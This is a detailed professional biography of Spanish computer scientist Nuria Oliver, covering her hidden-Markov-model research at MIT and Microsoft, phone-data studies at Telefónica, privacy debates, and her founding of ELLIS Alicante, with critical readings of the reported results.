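# Nuria Oliver: a professional biography, from the MIT Media Lab to ELLIS Alicante

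## Education in Spain and doctoral research at the MIT Media Lab, to 2000

Nuria Oliver is a Spanish computer scientist from Alicante who builds computational models of human behaviour. These programs use sensor or usage data to infer what people are doing or will probably do next. She held research posts at Microsoft, Telefónica and Vodafone, and now directs ELLIS Alicante, a non-profit foundation. It runs the local centre of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI research centres that she co-founded.

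### Posts and dates

Most of the dates up to 2017 in this table come from *Nuria Oliver*, her member entry at Academia Europaea. The later dates come from biographies and interviews.

| Years | Organisation | Post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992–1993 | Siemens R&D, Munich | Intern |
| 1994–1995 | Telefónica R&D, Madrid | Software engineer |
| 1995–2000 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Research assistant and doctoral student |
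| 2000–2007 | Microsoft Research, Redmond | Researcher |
| 2007–2016 | Telefónica R&D, Barcelona | Scientific Director |
| 2016– | Data-Pop Alliance, New York and Boston | Chief Data Scientist |
| 2017–2019 | Vodafone, London and Spain | Director of Research in Data Science |
| 2017–after 2022 | Vodafone Institute, Berlin | Chief Scientific Advisor |
| by 2021– | ELLIS Alicante | Co-founder and director |

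Biographers differ by a year on when Oliver worked at Microsoft. *Nuria Oliver*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, gives 2001 to 2008, while Academia Europaea gives 2000 to 2007. An MIT Media Lab alumni page, also titled *Nuria Oliver*, mostly settles the matter by placing Telefónica's offer at the end of 2007, after more than seven years at Microsoft. That puts her start in 2000 and her move to Barcelona around the turn of 2008. VIA Empresa's *Nuria Oliver* (2016), an interview from October 2016, places her departure from Telefónica two weeks earlier.

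The best available end date for Oliver's Vodafone research post is 2019. Two biographies, *Nuria Oliver* from CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) and *Cofounder and Vice-President, ELLIS* from the Spanish bank Santander, date the post 2017 to 2019. They share whole phrases and probably go back to one text, so they count as one source, but nothing contradicts them. Academia Europaea still gives the post as current, but in a list whose latest entries date from 2018. Oliver's advisory role at the Vodafone Institute lasted longer. She described it as current in early 2023, while ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver*, a biography with publications up to the autumn of 2026, puts it in the past and keeps the Data-Pop Alliance post in the present. She told VentureBeat (2021) that she had "recently" created her own foundation, and ELLIS Alicante's *Meet the Board* (2025) lists her as its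 director and as vice-president of the ELLIS board.

### From Alicante to MIT

Oliver comes from a humanities family, as she describes in a 2023 essay for *Communications of the ACM*. Her father is a philosopher who translates from Latin, and her mother teaches humanities subjects. In Oliver's last year of high school, a friend of her brother's who was studying telecommunication engineering in Madrid came to Alicante for the spring break and talked to her about what technology could do for society. She dates the start of her career to that conversation.

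She chose the same subject and city as her friend, and enrolled at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid for a degree that took six years. She told VentureBeat that in her third or fourth year, a professor in the mathematics department asked her to write a paper for an international conference. She wrote about neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the links between many simple units) and how human intelligence compares with artificial intelligence. The topic fascinated her enough that she did her master's project on computer vision, the part of AI that extracts information from images, and she continued in that field for her doctorate.

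Oliver did the Siemens internship in Munich during her degree. She graduated in 1994 with a national prize for telecommunication engineers, then worked for about a year as a software engineer at Telefónica's research arm in Madrid. A fellowship from the La Caixa Foundation, a Spanish charitable foundation, then paid for her doctoral study at MIT. Academia Europaea dates the fellowship to 1994 and IAPP to 1995, most likely because the foundation awarded it in 1994 and Oliver took it up in 1995.

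### Pentland's group and the thesis

At the MIT Media Lab, Oliver worked under Alex Pentland, whose students built systems that used cameras and other sensors to recognize what people were doing. Pentland's team was called the Vision and Modeling Group and was part of the Lab's Perceptual Computing Section. Both names appear at the top of *Understanding Expressive Action* (Wren, 1999), a thesis proposal by another of his students. The Lab now lists the group's former members, including Oliver, under Human Dynamics.

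Oliver remembers people at the Media Lab in the mid-1990s working on augmented reality, smart clothes, electronic ink and affective computing (machines that detect emotion). In her Media Lab alumni entry, she calls her time there her first real research experience and says she loved the mixture of disciplines and the steady stream of demos and talks. Her first project there, in 1995, was a program that recognised facial expressions in real time.

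That program became the earliest of four systems in her doctoral thesis, *Towards perceptual intelligence* (Oliver, 2000), which arranged them by the complexity of the behaviour. LAFTER finds and tracks one person's face in video and classifies its expression. The second system recognises Tai Chi gestures, in which two hands move in partial coordination. The third is a surveillance system that classifies how pairs of pedestrians interact. In the fourth, the SmartCar, the person acts through a machine, and the program has to recognise what the driver is doing from the road, the driver's head and the car's controls. Oliver's biographies describe the degree as a doctorate in artificial intelligence or in perceptual intelligence, while MIT's library lists the thesis under the Department of Architecture.

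Oliver judged every model by how often it put recordings in the test data in the right category. She also argued that because the behaviours were so generic, the approach should carry over to other systems in which people and machines act together, and that such systems could eventually adapt to what a person intends. Four working systems give that idea some support, but each had its own sensors and its own short list of behaviours. Oliver presented the idea as something she had reason to believe, not as a result.

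### One chain and two

Much of the thesis is based on the hidden Markov model (HMM), a statistical model of a sequence in which unseen states follow one another with fixed probabilities and each state produces observable data.

Take one hand making a gesture. The camera delivers the position of the hand many times a second. Behind those positions the modeller supposes a few phases, say raising, sweeping and lowering, which no camera records directly. These phases are the hidden states, and three sets of numbers complete the model:

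- starting probabilities, the chance that the gesture begins in each state;
- transition probabilities, the chance of each possible next state given the present one, whatever came earlier;
- output probabilities, which describe the positions that each state tends to produce. In Oliver's models these form a bell-shaped cloud with a centre (the mean) and a width and tilt (the covariance).

Write s₁, s₂, … for the states and o₁, o₂, … for the observed positions. The score of any one path through the states is a plain product:

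P(s₁) · p(o₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁) · p(o₂|s₂) · P(s₃|s₂) · p(o₃|s₃) · …

The Viterbi algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the highest-scoring path without trying every path. A gesture recogniser uses a separate HMM trained on examples of each gesture. It runs a new recording through all the models and picks the gesture whose model gives the highest score. This method can handle moderate differences in speed. If the probability of staying in a state is 0.9, the hand remains there for ten frames on average, but a stay of six or fifteen frames lowers the score only a little, so slow and quick performances can both fit the same model.

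Two-handed actions are hard to model with a hidden Markov model, which has only one state at a time. That state must hold everything about the past that matters for the future, so if each hand has three phases and the hands can drift out of step, the model needs nine states, one for every combination. In *Coupled hidden Markov models for complex action recognition*, Brand, Oliver and Pentland (1996) argued that the assumption of a single process is often wrong for vision and speech, and that it severely limits how well the models can perform.

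Their remedy was the coupled hidden Markov model (CHMM): two HMMs in which each chain's next state also depends on the other chain's current state. One chain follows the left hand and the other the right. Going from one frame to the next, the left hand's new state depends on where the left hand was and on where the right hand was, and the same holds the other way round. If s is the state of one chain and s′ that of the other, the single transition factor in the product above gives way to four:

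P(sₜ|sₜ₋₁) · P(sₜ|s′ₜ₋₁) · P(s′ₜ|s′ₜ₋₁) · P(s′ₜ|sₜ₋₁)

The two factors that link one chain to the other represent the coupling. Each hand also has its own output term, which is very important.

Coupling the chains makes the arithmetic harder, and some of the credit for handling it belongs to Matthew Brand, a co-author at the Lab. In a separate paper of his own, Brand had devised a quick approximation that follows only the most probable paths. For C chains of N states each, the computation per frame grows with (CN)², compared with N²ᶜ for a single chain with a state for every combination. For two chains, that means 36 against 81 with three states each, and 400 against 10,000 with ten. The difference mattered in practice for a program that had to keep up with live video in the 1990s. The thesis abstract presents the coupled architecture as novel, which is fair, though it came out of joint work.

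### The Tai Chi test

The clearest comparison of the two models is in a 1998 conference paper by Oliver, Rosario and Pentland, *Graphical Models for Recognizing Human Interactions*. They tested the models on three gestures from a seated form of Tai Chi: the left single whip, the left cobra and the left brush knee. Two cameras tracked each hand as a coloured blob and returned the three coordinates of its centre, giving six numbers per frame. The team collected 52 sequences, about 17 of each gesture.

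The single HMMs classified 36 of the 52 sequences correctly (69.2%), while the CHMMs classified all 52 correctly. Random guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

Why so large a gap? The authors traced it to the number of quantities that each model has to estimate from the data. They gave these counts for the largest of the best-scoring models:

| | Single HMM | CHMM |
| --- | --- | --- |
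| State-to-state probabilities | 25 | 27 |
| Output means | 30 | 18 |
| Output covariances | 180 | 54 |
| Total | 235 | 99 |

Nearly all of the difference is in the covariances. A covariance matrix records how the coordinates vary together, and its number of entries is the square of the number of coordinates. The single HMM treats both hands as one object with six coordinates, so each state needs 36 entries. Its 30 means, six per state, imply five states and so 180 covariance entries. Each chain in the CHMM covers one hand, with three coordinates, so each state needs only nine entries. Its 18 means, three per state, imply six states, presumably three per hand, and so 54 covariance entries.

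Such matrices are symmetric, so the authors' figures count many entries twice. Counting each distinct number once gives 105 against 36, which is still about three to one. (The 27 transition probabilities are harder to reconstruct. Four full three-by-three tables would hold 36, so the authors probably left some entries out of the count.)

The CHMM does not directly record how the left hand's position varies with the right hand's within a frame. It represents coordination only through the link between the hands' states. This seems a good trade-off for hands that move together loosely. It also makes the model more flexible, since three states per hand yield nine joint configurations, compared with five in the single HMM. A single chain with nine states would need 324 covariance entries, estimated from about 17 examples of each gesture.

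Oliver and her co-authors wrote that the gap arose because the CHMM needs far fewer training examples when two processes are partly independent, not because it is a more powerful model. They knew from earlier experiments that HMMs reach similar accuracy when training data are plentiful.

The authors reported that about a third of the 52 test sequences, or about 17, had also been used to train the models, which weakens the test. The model with the perfect score must have classified all the new sequences correctly, but there were only about 35 of them. A model with a true error rate of 8% would classify 35 sequences without a mistake about one time in twenty. The overlap may also have raised the HMMs' score. If they classified all 17 training sequences correctly, they got only 19 of the 35 new ones right, a little over half.

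The team also used the best of its trained models, chosen by cross-validation (repeatedly training on one part of the data and checking on the rest) within the same 52 sequences. This tends to raise the scores of both kinds of model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the coupled model learns more from little data on this kind of task, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of accuracy with other performers or a longer list of gestures.

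### Simulated walkers and real ones

Scarce data were a worse problem for the pedestrian system, because the behaviours of most interest in surveillance are usually the rarest. Oliver and her colleagues therefore created examples by programming software agents to walk about a virtual plaza and interact in five ways, such as following someone, or approaching, meeting and then either parting or walking on together. CHMMs trained on these simulated walkers served as a prior, a starting estimate to be corrected with real observations.

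For the real observations, the team recorded several hours of video of an open plaza. Their program separated moving blobs from the static background, tracked each person, and computed their position, speed and heading. For every pair of people, it also computed how quickly the distance between them was changing and how closely their directions and speeds agreed. Each chain of the CHMM represented one pedestrian. The model suits such encounters well because two people who meet influence each other without either fully determining what the other does.

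Trained only on simulated data, the models correctly recognised 90.9% of the cases without interaction, 93.7% of one type of interaction and 100% of the other two. After the researchers tuned the models with eight real examples of each interaction, accuracy on the remaining data rose to 100% in every category. They reported that at 95% accuracy the false alarm rate stayed below 0.01. Single HMMs did so badly at distinguishing interaction from no interaction that Oliver and colleagues left those results out.

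The first round is more striking than the second because models trained on simulated people worked on real people almost at once. However, the team had set the simulation's parameters from a general collection of real scenes.

The 100% scores in the second round are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers had found "more than 20 examples" of following and of two kinds of meeting, but it is unclear whether they meant 20 of each or 20 in total. Either way, the scores suggest small groups. Ten right out of eleven gives 90.9%, and fifteen out of sixteen gives 93.75%, so the whole improvement from tuning may reflect only two recordings. All the recordings also came from one plaza, although the researchers aimed to build a system that would work in almost any pedestrian scene.

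### The SmartCar

The car experiment was much larger. In *Graphical models for driver behavior recognition in a SmartCar*, Oliver and Pentland (2000) recorded a car's brake, gear, steering angle, speed and throttle, along with four video feeds covering the surrounding traffic, the driver's head and the driver's view. More than 70 people each drove the car around greater Boston for an hour and a quarter, close to 90 hours in all. Oliver and Pentland used these recordings to train HMMs and CHMMs for seven manoeuvres: passing, changing lanes to the left or right, turning left or right, starting and stopping.

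The aim here shifted from recognition to prediction, and on average the models identified a manoeuvre one second before it began. Drivers prepare before a manoeuvre, and the program might detect some of that preparation in the video of the driver's head and the road. Oliver and Pentland thought a second's notice would help a car transfer control between the driver and an assistance system, and prevent dangerous situations.

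Later researchers used neural networks to predict manoeuvres further ahead. *Brain4Cars* (2016) used networks with a built-in memory for sequences and data from 1,180 miles of city and motorway driving, and reports anticipating manoeuvres 3.5 seconds ahead. The two figures give only a rough idea of progress, because they come from different roads, sensors and sets of manoeuvres, and the later data covered only ten drivers. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres in one second and nearly 50 metres in 3.5 seconds.

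## Research at Microsoft, Telefónica and Vodafone: from office sensors to phone data

### SEER at Microsoft Research

At Microsoft Research, Oliver built SEER with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Ashutosh Garg of the University of Illinois. The system used hidden Markov models (HMMs) to infer what was happening in an office from two small microphones, a camera, and keyboard and mouse use. It distinguished six situations: a phone conversation, a face-to-face conversation, a presentation, a user busy with something else, a conversation out of the camera's view, and an empty room.

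The team began with ordinary HMMs, one per situation, and fed each of them all the sensor measurements in a single long list. Oliver, Horvitz and Garg (2002), in *Layered Representations for Human Activity Recognition*, report that these models needed a lot of training data for each office or user and still weren't accurate enough for a real application. Moving to another office usually meant training them again. The team's solution was the layered hidden Markov model, a stack of HMMs in which each layer passes its conclusions up to the next:

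1. The program cuts the raw signals into slices of less than 100 milliseconds and computes a few numbers from each, such as the energy of the sound or the share of the image that is moving.
2. The first layer of HMMs labels stretches of less than a second. Six audio models compete to explain the sound as speech, music, silence, background noise, a ringing phone or typing. Four video models do the same for nobody, one still person, one active person or several people. The best-fitting model in each group supplies the label.
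3. The second layer reads these labels, along with changes in the direction of the sound and the recent keyboard and mouse use, over 5 to 10 seconds. It has one HMM for each of the six situations, and again the best fit wins.

The model for a phone conversation therefore never handles raw sound. If the room gets noisier or the light changes, only the first layer should need retraining.

For the main test, the team recorded three users for a total of 60 minutes, ten minutes per situation. They trained the models on half of the data and tested them on the rest. SEER averaged 99.7% accuracy, while the single-layer models averaged 72.68%.

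The second figure doesn't match the paper's own table of errors. For single-layer models tuned to the test conditions, the table gives accuracies from 71% for the empty room to almost 100% for face-to-face conversation, averaging about 91%. Each situation had the same five minutes of test data, so this average should be close to the overall accuracy. The authors don't explain the gap, and the later journal version repeats both sets of numbers. The 72.68% may be an average over several runs, some with less tuning, since the authors report it with a standard deviation of 8.15 points. If so, SEER's lead over a well-prepared single-layer model was about nine points, not 27, though the single-layer model still made many times more errors. Its worst error was classifying an empty room as occupied, which happened a quarter of the time.

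*Layered representations for learning and inferring office activity from multiple sensory channels* (Oliver, Garg and Horvitz, 2004), the journal version, explains the advantage by counting the parameters each model must learn. In its example, a single-layer model needs 1,216 per situation, while SEER's second layer needs only 360. That comparison leaves out SEER's first layer, which by the same arithmetic adds about 2,100 parameters, shared by all six situations. With the first layer included, the totals are 7,296 for the single-layer model and roughly 4,300 for SEER, a saving of about 40%. Another advantage of the layers is that the team could train each one separately on its own examples.

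SEER also ran for several weeks in several offices. Oliver and her co-authors report that it worked almost perfectly after each move once they had retrained some of the first-layer models. This result matters more for a usable product than the 60-minute test does, but they give no figures for it.

### Telefónica and the phone as a sensor

Oliver turned to phones while still at Microsoft. In Barcelona City Council's *Nothing in excess; including technology*, an interview from her Telefónica years, she recalls her "epiphany" in 2005 that the mobile phone was the real personal computer, and her decision to work only with mobiles. Her first phone project was HealthGear, a sensor worn on the foot under a sock. It measured blood oxygen, heart rate and movement, and sent the readings to a phone, which analysed them for signs of sleep apnoea (pauses in breathing during sleep).

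Telefónica hired her at the end of 2007 to create and lead a research team in Barcelona and to help set up the research organisation around it. The Media Lab's alumni page describes her as the company's first Scientific Director, while CIFAR describes her as the first woman in the post. The team worked on multimedia at first. In one of its city projects, the researchers grouped the docking stations for Barcelona's public bicycles by how they filled and emptied over time. The resulting map only partly matched the city's official districts.

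A phone company can study behaviour through an app on the handset, which can record a great deal about one person who agrees to install it, or through the network, which covers millions of customers in much less detail. Oliver, Matic and Frias-Martinez (2015), in *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, explain that operators keep a billing record of each call or message, with the encrypted numbers, the time, the duration and the tower that carried it. The record locates the phone only to within the tower's coverage area, which ranges from under one square kilometre in a dense city to more than four in the countryside. These records exist only when someone uses the phone, but operators can also log location updates from idle phones, which give a fuller picture of movement but don't show who contacts whom.

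For a 2018 talk at the University of Washington, Oliver chose a study on inferring crime hotspots from network data and another on inferring boredom from handset data.

### Crime hotspots in London

The crime study came out of a "Datathon for Social Good" that Telefónica, the Open Data Institute and MIT held in London in September 2013. The organisers gave participants data from Smart Steps, a Telefónica product that divides a city into cells and estimates how many people are in each one. The data covered 124,119 cells in the London area over three weeks in December 2012 and early January 2013, with hourly estimates of the number of people, their sex and age group, and whether they were at home, at work or visiting.

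In *Once Upon a Crime* (2014), Bogomolov, Lepri and colleagues, including Oliver and her former supervisor Pentland, used these data to predict which cells would be crime hotspots in January 2013. They defined a hotspot as a cell with more than the median of five crimes that month. From the hourly figures they computed about 6,000 features, including averages, day-to-day variation and entropy (a measure of how mixed and irregular the crowd in a cell is). They kept the 68 most useful features, trained a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) on 80% of the data, and tested it on the rest.

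| Data used by the model | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (always picks the commoner class) | 53.15% | 0.50 |
| Borough statistics | 62.18% | 0.58 |
| Phone data | 68.37% | 0.63 |
| Both | 69.54% | 0.64 |

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random hotspot above a random quieter cell, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The borough statistics were 68 official measures, such as employment, house prices and migration, which are expensive to collect and often years old. The phone data outperformed them by six points, and combining the two raised accuracy by only about one more point, which is within the margin of error. The 20 most useful features all came from phones, and 11 of them concerned the share of people at home.

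Phone data clearly carry some information about where crime happens. It is harder to judge how useful that is to a police force, because the researchers didn't compare their model with the simplest alternative, a map of the previous month's crimes, although the organisers had supplied the December figures. They said they avoided crime history because methods based on it cannot assess places that have none, whereas their model could flag a new area that resembles known hotspots.

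However, the test probably didn't include such places. The crime counts per cell start at one and average 8.2. If that average applied to all 124,119 cells, London would have had about a million crimes in one month, so the test must have used far fewer cells, apparently only those with at least one recorded crime. The model therefore separated places with more crime from places with less, and a cell with six crimes counted the same as one with 289.

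The word "predict" also needs care, because the phone data run to 5 January and so overlap with the month whose crimes the model was supposed to forecast. The team also assigned cells to the training and test sets at random, so a test cell could have close neighbours in the training set. It would have been fairer to train the model on one part of the city or one month and test it on another. The team acknowledges that three weeks of phone data and monthly crime totals limited what it could check.

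### Boredom on the handset

The boredom study had far fewer participants but collected much more data on each. For *When Attention is not Scarce* (2015), Pielot, Dingler and colleagues released an Android app called Borapp in June 2014. Several times a day, it prompted users to rate their agreement with the statement "Right now, I feel bored" on a five-point scale. It also logged calls, messages, notifications, screen unlocks, app use, light and noise levels, and data traffic. Participants had to keep the app running for two weeks and answer an average of six questions a day, and they received a €20 gift card. After the team removed seven people whose answers hardly varied, 54 participants and 4,398 answers remained.

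The researchers defined boredom in two ways. The absolute definition counted people as bored when they agreed with the statement, as they did in 10% of the answers. The relative definition counted them as bored when they scored somewhat above their own average, which happened in 35%. A random forest reached an AUC of 74.6% on the relative definition. The best result, 82.9%, came from using the absolute definition and adding data from a questionnaire on how easily people get bored, which 22 of the 54 participants had filled in.

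The lower figure is probably the better guide to how well the model detects boredom. Some participants called themselves bored much more often than others, so under the absolute definition a model can score well partly by identifying the phone's owner. Its inputs included age and sex, and the paper doesn't report whether each person's answers were kept together when the data were split for testing. Under the relative definition, a model tuned to detect half of the bored moments was right in 62% of the cases it flagged.

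Bored people tended to have received their last call or message longer ago, but to have made or sent one more recently. They also tended to use more apps and to have checked their notifications more recently. Each of these links was weak on its own, so the model had to combine many of them.

In a second study, the team put the trained model on the phones of 16 new people and had the app suggest articles from BuzzFeed, a news and entertainment site. The median participant opened 20.5% of the suggestions when the model inferred boredom and 8% when it did not. The median rates for opening the site and staying at least 30 seconds were 15% and 4%. This is a better test than the first because the model had not been trained on these people's data, but it doesn't show that boredom caused the clicks. The model relies heavily on signs of recent phone use, and people already using their phones may be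 more likely to tap a notification, whether or not they are bored. The team calls the findings preliminary.

They openly acknowledged the commercial interest in this research, since companies earn money from attention and benefit from knowing when people have some to spare. They also suggested better uses, such as prompting people to clear a to-do list or reflect, but the experiment tested only the entertainment site. Oliver was more critical of phone habits in the Barcelona interview, where she said that technology is "designed to be addictive" and worried that people were losing the ability to do nothing.

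### What phones can show and laboratories cannot

In the SEER test, the researchers knew the right answer for every second because they had deliberately recorded each situation. Borapp's users could ignore its questions, and the Borapp team suspects that users did so more often when they were busy. The London team could check its results only against recorded crime, and some areas report less of their crime than others.

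Researchers in a laboratory can also create the condition they want to study. Pielot and colleagues mention a psychology experiment in which people left alone with their thoughts for a few minutes chose to give themselves electric shocks. The researchers imposed the idleness, so they could draw some conclusions about its effects. The Borapp study recorded boredom only as it occurred, so Pielot and colleagues report correlations and avoid causal claims.

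A study of three people in an office cannot show how boredom rises towards the evening or how a city's population moves after an earthquake. Researchers usually use surveys for questions of that size, but Oliver, Matic and Frias-Martinez point out that surveys are expensive, depend on memory and capture a single moment, while phone records can follow a population continuously through an epidemic. They cite two studies that compared surveys with phone records for modelling the spread of disease. Both recommended using the records, alone or alongside surveys. Oliver later applied this argument during the COVID-19 pandemic.

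### Data-Pop Alliance and Vodafone

After Oliver left Telefónica, her work shifted towards when and how such data should be used. Data-Pop Alliance, a non-profit that promotes the use of data for development, made her its first Chief Data Scientist on 8 November 2016. She was to guide its data analysis projects, oversee part of its work on the governance of algorithms, help with training for women and girls in Africa and other developing regions, and build partnerships.

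At the beginning of 2017, she also became Vodafone's first Director of Research in Data Science. She set the company's research agenda in the field, arranged collaborations with universities, and represented Vodafone at conferences. She told VentureBeat that she had created the area of data and AI for social good at both Telefónica and Vodafone. The term refers to using large data sets, often aggregated phone records, for public purposes such as health, safety or disaster relief.

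She also filed about 40 patents during her years in industry. The Media Lab page lists 40 as "filed/granted", and CIFAR lists more than 40 as filed. According to VentureBeat, she "earned" 41, but that number probably includes applications.

### Privacy, fairness and the use of phone data

Removing names from phone records does little to protect the people in them. *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (de Montjoye, Gambs et al., 2018) cites a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Anyone who knows four places where someone has been, and when, could therefore find that person's record and see the rest of their movements. Oliver co-wrote the paper with 20 others as a member of Vodafone Research.

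The authors also thought that too much caution could do harm. During the Ebola epidemic, qualified researchers, some of the authors among them, couldn't get phone data in time, partly because of privacy concerns. They proposed four ways for operators to share data:

| Model | What outsiders get | Main privacy risk | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited release | A reduced and altered copy of the records, under contract | Someone re-identifies the customers | Early exploration by a limited group |
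| Pre-computed indicators | Statistics, such as flows between areas | Exposure of an ethnic, religious or other group | Open publication |
| Remote access | Supervised access to records on the operator's premises | Someone re-identifies a particular person | Near real-time work by highly trusted researchers |
| Question-and-answer | Answers to approved questions | An attacker breaks into the server | Regular use by many organisations |

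The Open Algorithms project (OPAL) applies the question-and-answer idea to public policy. Data-Pop Alliance ran it with the phone company Orange, the MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London and the World Economic Forum. If a planning office wants to know how many people travel between two cities, it sends a request through the OPAL platform. A certified program then runs on the phone company's own servers, and only the result leaves them. *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016), which Oliver co-wrote at Data-Pop Alliance, describes this as "sending the code to the data". The paper presents OPAL as work in progress, so it explains the design but gives no evidence of results.

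Even a secure system can produce unfair decisions, and the London study is a good example. Asked about the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, Oliver replied that the method examines places, not people. This is true, and it removes the danger of labelling an individual as a future criminal. But if the police patrol a flagged area more heavily, its residents face more stops, and officers may record more offences there, which then seem to confirm the prediction. The London model's final features also included the proportion of residents born abroad.

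Lepri and colleagues raise much the same objections. They warn that policing algorithms which rely on postcodes can come to associate poor African-American neighbourhoods with crime, and that biased data can serve both as the reason for using an algorithm and as the proof that it works. They propose making algorithms open to inspection and preferring models that people can understand when a decision affects someone's life. The London model would have trouble meeting that standard, because its second most useful feature was the day-to-day variation in the average share of people at home, and it is hard to see how a resident could dispute a police decision based on that.

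They also ask that companies use personal data only with explicit consent, and that people own and control their data. Borapp met the first condition, because users saw what it would collect and how the team would store and use the data before they agreed. The London study relied on aggregation instead, and the paper describes no step at which Telefónica's customers gave permission. Lepri and colleagues accept the analysis of anonymous, aggregated data as long as it preserves privacy. The 2018 paper is more sceptical of aggregation, and notes that researchers had recently begun to question how much protection it gives.

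Their last proposal is to test data-driven policies with volunteers first. Telefónica had helped to launch such a "living lab" in the Italian city of Trento, where researchers followed more than 100 families for over three years through their phones and questionnaires. The researchers also asked participants what their data were worth to them. According to Oliver, people put the highest price on their location, which also makes phone records so useful for studying cities, but the sums came to only a few dozen euros per person.

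## Co-founding ELLIS, directing ELLIS Alicante and serving public bodies

### Why European researchers founded ELLIS

ELLIS grew out of a worry that Europe was losing its best machine-learning researchers. In the *ELLIS Open Letter* of 24 April 2018, leading researchers wrote that many of the best laboratories and doctoral programmes were in North America, and that companies now did much of the basic research and paid more than universities. Most of those companies were under American or Chinese control. According to Nature's *Europe's AI researchers launch professional body over fears of falling behind* (2018), almost 200 researchers wrote the letter.

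They proposed an organisation run jointly by governments, like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, with sites in several countries and a shared doctoral programme. Each site could aim for about €100 million of infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million within ten years.

On 6 December 2018, at a conference in Montreal, the researchers founded something more modest, a professional association that would try to build the rest. ELLIS's founding announcement names seven of the people involved, among them Bernhard Schölkopf, Sepp Hochreiter and Max Welling, and adds "many more". Oliver is not one of the seven, but she appears further down as a Vodafone director who supports the initiative because Europe "urgently needs to invest" in AI talent. ELLIS now calls her a co-founder, which is consistent with the open-ended list, but Schölkopf led the effort and became the first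 president.

Oliver was already vice-president of ELLIS while she worked for the Valencian government during the pandemic, according to her speaker biography for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference. In 2025, the members elected a board for two more years. Oliver stayed on as vice-president, and Serge Belongie of the University of Copenhagen succeeded Schölkopf. ELLIS (2025) describes the board as its main decision-making body, which sets the network's strategy.

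### A unit for Alicante

ELLIS opened a call for local research centres, or units, in 2019 and received 28 proposals from 13 countries. Each promised at least €1.5 million a year in local funding for at least five years, with a fifth of it reserved for exchanges, workshops and other network activities. Scientists from other countries reviewed each proposal. On 11 December, ELLIS (2019) announced the 17 winners, including Alicante, Oxford, ETH Zürich and Tübingen. Oliver was among the directors.

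Alicante was an unusual choice because it had no existing institute. ELLIS Alicante (2026) describes itself as the first Spanish unit and the only one in the network created from scratch. The selection committee looked for proven scientific excellence, so the proposal presumably relied heavily on Oliver's own record.

The foundation was established on 25 May 2020 as a private non-profit. According to ELLIS Alicante (2020), 40 founders gave €1,000 each, and the Valencian government committed €1.5 million a year, the minimum required by the ELLIS call. In September, ELLIS inaugurated Alicante's unit and 29 others.

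The foundation has had to manage on much less. For 2025, the regional government granted it €380,000, about a quarter of the original commitment. The foundation's entire spending from 2021 to 2025 came to €3.1 million, while five years at the promised rate would have brought €7.5 million from the region alone. ELLIS Alicante's *Cuentas anuales 2025*, its audited accounts, break down the year's income as follows:

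| Source of income, 2025 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Valencian government | €370,000 |
| Intel (two research gifts) | €141,000 |
| Fundación Banco Sabadell | €104,000 |
| ELIAS, an EU research project | €103,000 |
| Private donations | €29,000 |
| Sponsorship and other income | €47,000 |
| Total | €795,000 |

The regional money also comes late. The government approved the 2025 grant on 19 November 2025. It was €40,000 less than the foundation had planned for, and the shortfall limited some activities. None of the grant had arrived by the end of December, and a first €152,000 came in May 2026. The foundation lost money every year from 2021 to 2023. Two years of surpluses then brought its own funds back above zero, to about €18,000 at the end of 2025. European money may make it less dependent on the region. A second EU project, ELLIOT, which develops large AI models that handle several kinds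 of data, is due to bring in €596,000 between 2025 and 2029.

The foundation had nine employees at the end of 2025: four doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers and three people in management and administration. ELLIS Alicante's *Annual Report 2025* gives larger numbers, including 11 doctoral students, but seems to count everyone who was there at any point during the year, including visitors from other universities. It also lists 21 associated researchers, who work elsewhere. Pentland, Oliver's doctoral supervisor, and Bruno Lepri, her co-author on the London crime study, sit on the scientific advisory board.

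The institute is small, and its yearly spending is about a fortieth of the budget proposed for one site in the 2018 letter. The network has grown faster. By 2025, it had 41 units, two larger institutes and one associate unit in 17 countries, with about 2,000 members.

### Why Oliver left industry

Oliver explains the move in *A Philosopher's Daughter Navigates a Career in AI* (2023). She writes that she wants to create technology that understands people as a first step towards helping them, but that its impact "is not always positive, which concerns me". She calls this worry the main reason for her latest career change. She fears that the transformation AI brings will leave out millions of people, and that its effects will be harmful unless people work actively to make them good.

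According to the essay, Oliver also chose the name "Institute of Humanity-centric AI" because the foundation is devoted to AI for social good. "Humanity-centric" therefore refers to who benefits from innovation, which should bring progress and prosperity "for all, not only for a few". An app that is pleasant and easy to use can still fail Oliver's test if it keeps people on their phones for longer than is good for them. She made a similar point to VentureBeat, asking why nobody designs technology that suggests turning it off when it is having a bad effect.

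The idea gives little guidance for choosing research projects, since few laboratories would say that they work only for a small group. Oliver also kept some ties to industry. She continued to advise the Vodafone Institute for several years, and Intel was the foundation's second-largest source of income in 2025. However, Intel's agreements describe its money as unrestricted gifts for open research, which leaves the foundation freer than a commercial contract would.

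### Commissioner during the pandemic

The Valencian president's office appointed Oliver its commissioner for AI and data science against COVID-19 in March 2020, two months before the foundation existed. She held the honorary, unpaid post until 2022. ISPOR's *Nuria Oliver, PhD*, a speaker biography from a health economics society, says she led more than 20 scientists. They modelled how people moved around the region and how the disease spread, and analysed data to answer the government's policy questions.

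This gave Oliver a chance to act on the argument she had made at Telefónica that phone data could help manage epidemics. In June 2020, she and 23 co-authors repeated the case for using such data in *Science Advances*. But phone records cannot show whether someone has a cough, has lost their income or could isolate at home. To find out, Oliver's team launched an online survey, which drew more than 700,000 participants.

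Anyone could choose to take part, which limits what the survey can show. A random sample of 700,000 people would estimate a percentage with a margin of error of about 0.1 points, but that calculation does not apply to volunteers. Suppose that 5% of the population has symptoms and that people with symptoms are twice as likely to answer. The survey would then put the figure at 9.5%, and another million answers would not reduce the error. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, such as older people, but only for characteristics they have measured, so this does not correct for differences in how worried people are about the virus.

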